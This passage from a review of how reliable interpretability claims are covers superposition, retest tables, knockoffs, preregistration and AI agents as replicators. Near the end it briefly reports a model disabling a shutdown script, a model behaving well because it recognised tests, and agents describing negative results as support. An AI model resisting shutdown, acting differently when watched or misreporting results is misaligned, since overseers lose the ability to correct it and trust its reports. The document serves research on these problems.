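Influential claims that a network cannot be understood in a certain way also need retesting. In 2020, *Zoom In*, an article on image classifiers, described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. This explanation was a main reason for studying SAE features instead of neurons.

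Nick Cammarata helped find the car circuit in 2019. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and his colleagues had misread it. If the network stored the car in a combination of dog neurons, later neurons should recover it from that combination, but none do. He knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

He also retrained the image model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original had been easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Because this result didn't show what the old neurons were doing, he also retrained the original design and tracked its least interpretable neurons during training. They seemed to begin responding to related concepts, much as a language-model neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and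 then to "do it yourself".

Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

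The two figures are based on different models, tools and standards. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations the analysis includes and on what counts as a single function. The 90% would also be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for random directions, since annotators of BERT found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model could predict their behaviour. Given a description, a second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text seldom contains near misses, so this is a fairly easy test, as the earlier example of the "year 2000 and 2001" neuron showed. Writing new text from the descriptions was harder, but some of that text activated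 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Other teams have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

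This result is compatible with at least some of the older evidence because it addresses a different question. One neuron in a Llama model activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John". The neuron therefore has a single role when judged by its output, even though it mixes concepts when judged by its inputs.

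*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far these findings extend. Tigges and colleagues had removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested, and their model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues had studied, the share kept under their rule rose from 7.8% to about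 18% when inneratom-ai counted a group of neurons they had left untouched. These results mean that a full account of any one prediction would be longer, but they don't show that the neurons' labels are wrong. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the findings rest on, and suggested trying nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. This is a reasonable request, since BERT's neurons seemed to change their meaning from one collection of text to another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of Cammarata's conclusion but expects superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry many more concepts than any one layer uses.

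According to one of the people who found it, the car circuit is therefore poor evidence for superposition. The wider claim that language-model neurons mix unrelated concepts is disputed, and no independent labelling study has yet tested the claim proposed to replace it.

### Survival by strength of claim

The table sorts these cases by the four strengths of claim introduced for the IOI circuit. The last column is a judgement based on the retests.

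| Strength | Case | Result of retests | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts matter | Induction, IOI and greater-than circuits | Removing them does more harm than removing random edges | Held |
| The parts matter | Docstring circuit | The result depends on where the random edges come from | Unsettled |
| The parts suffice | All four circuits | They beat random circuits, but none passed the equivalence test | Held loosely, failed strictly |
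| A stated algorithm | Induction heads | Several kinds of evidence agree | Held |
| A stated algorithm | The clock, in the original network | The account covers all the weights | Held |
| A stated algorithm | Three steps for IOI | The model usually succeeds where the steps should fail | Failed as stated |
| A stated algorithm | Matrices and cosets for groups (two claims) | Each was partly right | Unsettled |
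| A stated algorithm | Docstring circuit | Two accounts fit | Unsettled |
| The same account elsewhere | Induction heads | They recur in many models | Held |
| The same account elsewhere | The clock | Other networks use the pizza | Failed |
| The same account elsewhere | IOI circuit | Other models have been checked only in part | Unsettled |
| The same account elsewhere | Neurons mix unrelated concepts | Recent work disputes it | Unsettled |

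These are famous cases, not a random sample of published explanations, so the selection could bias the result in either direction. Clear, well-supported claims attract attention, which would make the field look better than it is, but researchers may also choose to retest claims they doubt, which would make it look worse.

The share of retested claims that survive can differ from the share of published claims that are true, because researchers may retest true and false claims at different rates. Suppose that 40 of 100 published claims are true. If researchers retest 20% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, they will retest eight true and six false claims, and 57% of those will survive a perfect test. If they retest 10% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, only 25% will survive.

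The next table uses these cases to give ranges for the share of such claims that would survive retesting. The ranges are illustrative, and their error is unknown. The lower end counts every unsettled case as a failure and assumes that surviving claims were twice as likely to be retested as failing ones. The upper end counts unsettled cases as successes and assumes the reverse. Each calculation also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common way to keep a tiny sample from giving 0% or 100%.

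| Claim | Held | Unsettled | Failed | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts matter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50–91% |
| The parts beat random circuits | 4 | 0 | 0 | 71–91% |
| The parts pass the equivalence test | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9–29% |
| The parts carry out the stated algorithm | 2 | 3 | 1 | 23–86% |
| The same account holds elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20–80% |

For algorithms, the lower end of the range starts from two successes in six. Adding the imaginary success and failure makes three in eight, or odds of 0.6. Halving the odds to allow for selection gives 0.3, or a probability of 23%. The upper end starts from five in six, which becomes six in eight, or odds of 3. Doubling the odds gives 6, or a probability of 86%.

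The two rows about sufficiency describe the same four circuits, but their ranges do not overlap because one test is stricter than the other. The other ranges are wide mainly because there are few cases and many of them are unsettled. If one more algorithm failed a retest, the range for algorithms would move from 23–86% to 20–80%.

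## Practices that would raise the share of true claims

Most retests of well-known explanations came after publication, often by years. Researchers could reject more false explanations before publishing by changing the quantities in Ioannidis's formula. Comparisons with null models lower the false-alarm rate α, and commitments made in advance lower the bias u. Predictions about unseen cases can strengthen the evidence for a single claim.

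### Null models and false-discovery control

Routine comparison with random networks is among the least demanding ways to lower α. The significance test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* needs only about 20 random networks for one claim, but it is impractical for a large set of features. With a simple correction for multiple comparisons, testing 512 SAE features would take at least 10,239 random networks.

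Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature its own decoy. The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false. A false discovery rate of 10% corresponds to an average PPV of about 90%, so researchers can aim for a chosen PPV without knowing the prior odds.

Enkhbayar looked for features in Pythia-70M that carry information about whether a film review is positive:

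1. **Choose the candidates.** The SAE had 32,768 features. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences through the model and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation.
2. **Make the decoys.** For each feature, Enkhbayar generated an artificial variable, its knockoff. A knockoff should correlate with the other features as the original does, but it contains no extra information about the reviews because its construction ignores their labels.
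3. **Let features and decoys compete.** A single classifier predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. **Set the threshold.** An uninformative feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many uninformative ones scored t or higher by luck. The threshold is the smallest t that satisfies

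(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. For the rule to hold, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information and that the other 75% are noise. The claim about noise doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false discoveries but not how many informative features it misses. It probably missed some here, since 332 of the 512 features had positive scores and at most about half would be expected to if all were uninformative. The 10% limit is also an average over repeated uses of the method, so this set could contain more than 13 false discoveries.

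The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are often zero on most inputs, and one of the selected features was active on only 5% of sentences. The experiment also covered only one layer of one model with one random seed. Enkhbayar notes that the computation required grows with the square of the number of features.

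Even a perfect result would support only the claim that a feature is associated with the labels. It wouldn't show that the model uses the feature, or that the model's training produced it, since probes can detect sentiment in random networks too. Running the same procedure on an SAE trained on a random network would help test whether the feature depends on the model's training.

### Preregistration

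Researchers preregister a study by publicly committing to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. This lowers u because they cannot quietly switch to an analysis that gives a better result. Medical researchers have done it for decades, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov has gathered more than half a million entries since it opened in 2000.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration most. A psychologist has to recruit new participants to try another version of a study, but a researcher testing a language model can try another prompt in seconds for a few cents. Vaccaro simulated studies of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could truthfully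 report consistent anchoring in three models while leaving out the settings that gave different results.

Vaccaro writes about experiments on behaviour, but circuit studies are also easy to repeat and leave researchers many choices. Researchers who use her template must state the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for discarding responses and the result that would count as success. They are also asked how many versions they tried beforehand. It is acceptable for a team to test 15 prompts and register the best, but readers should know that the prompt was selected. For a circuit study, the equivalent would be to fix the prompts, ablation, metric and threshold in advance, and to list the ones already tried.

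In psychology, preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This may be because preregistration reduces bias, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful or choose different questions.

A few recent studies of neural networks have used preregistration. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a paper on which rules a model retains during training, lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also named in advance seven kinds of result that would count against its hypotheses, and two occurred. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports two registered verdicts that its authors say they would rather have avoided. Without a registered plan, such results are easy to leave out of a paper. But these researchers chose to preregister, so their studies provide little evidence of how well preregistration would work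 if journals required it.

A threshold set in advance is useful only if a false explanation could miss it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four thresholds for its account of a small transformer, covering how closely the account matched the network's outputs and weights and how well it predicted the effects of patching and ablation. The paper acknowledges that the account was certain to meet three of them on that network, because it was built from the network's own trained weights. It missed the fourth, with an error 1.74 times the limit. When the paper applied the account to separately trained networks, the account could have missed any of the four thresholds. Predicted and measured effects had correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69 on those networks, where the threshold was 0.99.

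Preregistration is also easier to get around in this field than in drug trials. Patients in a planned trial have not yet produced any data, but anyone can download GPT-2 small and run an experiment before registering it. The date on a plan therefore doesn't show whether the team had already seen the results when it wrote the plan.

### When to stop and which settings to report

Researchers also choose when to stop collecting data. A team might check a circuit's score after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts and stop once it clears the threshold, which gives a poor circuit several chances to pass. He and colleagues propose registering a budget as well as a claim. A team can use a small pilot to estimate how many interventions the main test will need, then commit to that number before starting it.

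*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead lets researchers check their results as often as they like, because its error bounds stay valid under repeated checking. In one version, each possible value of a circuit's true average score is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets against that value as results arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So the researcher can rule out a value as soon as the gambler betting against it reaches 20 dollars.

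Asiaee tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by measuring how much of GPT-2 small's normal logit difference they restored on altered prompts. The betting method required 357 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit restored at least 95% on average, and 840 for the 3-head circuit. A simpler bound could not establish this for either circuit with 2,000 prompts.

These bounds cover only the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts. Circuits of five different sizes all passed at 95%, so passing can't show which is right, and Asiaee says the method does not solve this problem. The score is also capped at 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit.

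Teams can further reduce u by running several defensible settings and reporting all of them, as Mahale did. The extra computing is often feasible, and the results can differ a lot. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when about a tenth of those units took their values from another image, but only 69% when half did. Reporting both figures prevents a team from presenting 99% as the only answer, though it doesn't settle which intervention is right.

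### Blind predictions on new models

Researchers can close the loophole in preregistration by making predictions about networks that don't exist yet. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when small transformers will learn the copying behaviour of induction heads. The criteria for each blind test were fixed before the test networks were trained, so nobody could have seen the results. Two of the conditions registered as counting against the predictions were met. The plans were kept in the paper's own public repository, though an outside registry would have been more convincing.

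Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, makes blind prediction the first stage of a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register how to score it, and only then generate the test data.
2. **Intervene.** Change the proposed mechanism directly, with suitable controls, and check how the effect depends on the size of the change.
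3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim still holds under new conditions, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied the procedure to a claim about internal dimensions that do not vary with the input in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new networks, the blind predictions had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 92.0%. Interventions on the proposed mechanism caused the expected disruption in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

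Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds. This shows that the procedure can reject hypotheses, but one can't calculate α without knowing which of the 15 were false.

Researchers can train hundreds of new networks when the networks are tiny, but not when each is a large language model. The procedure also applies to claims about a population of networks, whereas many published claims concern one model. Nobody can test the role of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small on 300 new copies, because a different head may have that role in a newly trained copy. For such claims, researchers can make blind predictions about new prompts, ideally prompts for which rival explanations predict different results. For the IOI circuit, someone could have registered the prediction that the model would do no better than chance when both names are repeated, which would have proved false.

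### What several practices add together

The table starts with the same 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, and the lax, biased test from the worked example. That test passes 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, with u at 0.3. The figures for all the improvements are invented. Preregistration lowers u to 0.1. Null models lower α to 0.2 but also lower the detection rate to 0.7. Finally, researchers make a blind prediction from each claim that has passed so far, and the prediction succeeds for 80% of the true ones.

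| Practices added | True claims accepted (of 200) | False claims accepted (of 800) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 520 | 0.25 |
| Preregistration | 164 | 440 | 0.27 |
| Null models | 158 | 352 | 0.31 |
| Both | 146 | 224 | 0.39 |
| Both, then a blind prediction with independent errors | 117 | 45 | 0.72 |
| Both, then a blind prediction with correlated errors | 117 | 112 | 0.51 |

Preregistration alone hardly changes PPV, but it helps more once null models have made the test stricter, raising PPV from 0.31 to 0.39.

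The blind prediction adds less if it shares a weakness with the earlier tests. Of the remaining false claims, 20% pass it if its errors are independent of those in the earlier tests, and 50% pass if the errors are correlated. Errors could be correlated if the new prompts use the same templates as the old ones, because an explanation that fits those templates by accident would also fit the new prompts.

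A second test is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, patching can switch on a dormant route, and reading a head's weights avoids this problem because it doesn't change the activations. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of evidence for the Name Movers.

These practices also lead researchers to reject some true claims. In the table, the number of true claims accepted falls from 172 to 117, so researchers would discard or delay 55 correct explanations while removing more than 400 false ones.

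### Stating causal assumptions

Readers can judge whether two tests share a weakness only if they know what each test assumes. Lin and Liu found no section on causal assumptions in any of the papers they audited. In the larger audit, of 30 papers, the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. These can't show whether the full paper has such a section, so finding none in 30 is weak evidence. In the smaller audit, which included a search of the main text, six of the ten papers discussed some of their assumptions.

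Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

1. say in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that links the evidence to that cause;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one;
4. for each main assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were wrong, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

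For the IOI circuit, they would list the assumptions that no routes outside the circuit exist or become active under patching, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Their claim that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel routes is too harsh, since that team reported both the Backup Name Movers and the gap in its circuit. A numbered list of assumptions would still have made it easier to see which claims the gap undermined.

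This kind of disclosure requires little more than some writing and perhaps one extra experiment. It might raise PPV, because researchers who can't defend a causal claim could publish a weaker one that is more likely to be true. It does not make a false assumption true, and by itself it leaves α unchanged.

### Continuous review and replication

The continued review that Lan and colleagues call for would take place on a shared platform. Researchers could post the replications, failed attempts and small corrections that are now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Making failed attempts visible would reduce the effect of selective reporting.

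The platform would also record which claims depend on which. If a later experiment undermined an assumption, the platform would warn people following the claims that relied on it. Lan and colleagues hope to attract contributors by giving them public credit for reviews and partial results, much as programmers build a portfolio on GitHub. They acknowledge that the platform would need active users and that they have not yet recruited any. Recruiting them may be harder than building the site, because checking other people's work takes time and brings little prestige.

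Second Look Research replicates studies in interpretability and AI safety and releases the code. It has begun testing whether older findings hold in newer models, and expects each rerun to cost up to about $5,000 once the code works. Much of this work concerns models' behaviour, so it is relevant to only some mechanistic claims. Rerunning code on a new model tests whether a finding generalises, but it repeats any mistakes in the code. Rewriting the code from the paper's description takes longer but is more likely to expose such mistakes.

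### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could make replication take much less work. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one did. The agent designed its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. Another model compared its descriptions with the published ones. They often matched, but the agent did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results to interpret.

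Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed heads by layer and number and described their roles without running any experiments. During the replication, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, so nobody reading its answers would have noticed that it already knew the circuit. If an agent repeats a published label whatever the experiments show, true and false labels pass equally often and the replication provides no evidence. This problem should grow as newer models train on more interpretability papers.

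To test whether the agent was using the evidence, the team mixed the experimental results with shuffled values. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone, though memory may have helped it at lower levels of noise.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team used the effects of such swaps to score how well heads were grouped, from −1 to 1. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the original groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. A group can do well on this check and still have the wrong label, because the check only tests whether the heads belong together.

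Agents may be more useful for testing claims on newly trained networks, because those networks have no published answers to recall. Someone still has to check the agents' conclusions, since Bai and colleagues found that some agents described negative results as support for a claim.

### Judging work by its usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team says it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now tries to choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on a concrete task, and use the simplest method that works.

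The change came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, and feels that it learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tests, in which SAE-based probes mostly failed to beat ordinary probes on new kinds of data. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

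Simple methods sometimes make interpretability tools unnecessary. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This was useful to know even without a full account of how the model detects a test. But treating 8% as the model's natural rate requires the same controls as any other mechanistic claim, because it assumes that the subtraction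 removed the model's awareness of being tested and did little else.

Comparing a method with simple baselines can show that it is useful without showing that the explanation behind it is true. CircuitKIT's pruning tests showed that a more faithful circuit can be a worse guide to what to remove. The pragmatic approach therefore replaces some claims about mechanisms with claims that are easier to check, such as "this method detects lies better than asking the model".

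Practical tasks can mislead too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, warns that the more researchers optimise for a task, the less well it represents the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the metric, rather than compromise between the two.

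The choice is less stark when the practical task also tests understanding. In one experiment that the DeepMind team recommends, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. To succeed, the second group had to find out something true about the model, and the first group could check their answer because it knew the goal.

### Exploration and false assurance

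Some researchers worry that rules would discourage exploration. The DeepMind team accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, and says its members disagree about how much to encourage it. The team recommends exploring freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, then looking for a task that tests the result. Lan and colleagues likewise want guidelines to set minimal requirements and remain open to revision.

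Researchers can leave most of these practices until they have a claim to confirm. Vaccaro's template lets them label an analysis as exploratory, so readers know to give it lower prior odds. A team could explore one set of prompts or networks and keep another for testing. Strict thresholds can also lead to discoveries. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, failures across networks led to the main finding, that separately trained models hold similar information in rotated coordinates.

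The more serious worry is that a completed checklist will make a weak claim look strong. Lin and Liu expect that some authors would fill an assumptions section with standard phrases, and they ask reviewers to look for real tests. Lan and colleagues say that meeting their guidelines should be only one consideration among many. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* discloses that three of its four criteria were impossible to fail, but a paper that disclosed less could have advertised three passes out of four.

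Researchers could measure this risk by testing the checklist on explanations of compiled networks. They could write some correct explanations and some plausible wrong ones that name the right components but the wrong algorithm, then have reviewers apply the checklist without knowing which are which. The share of wrong explanations that passed would be the checklist's false-alarm rate.
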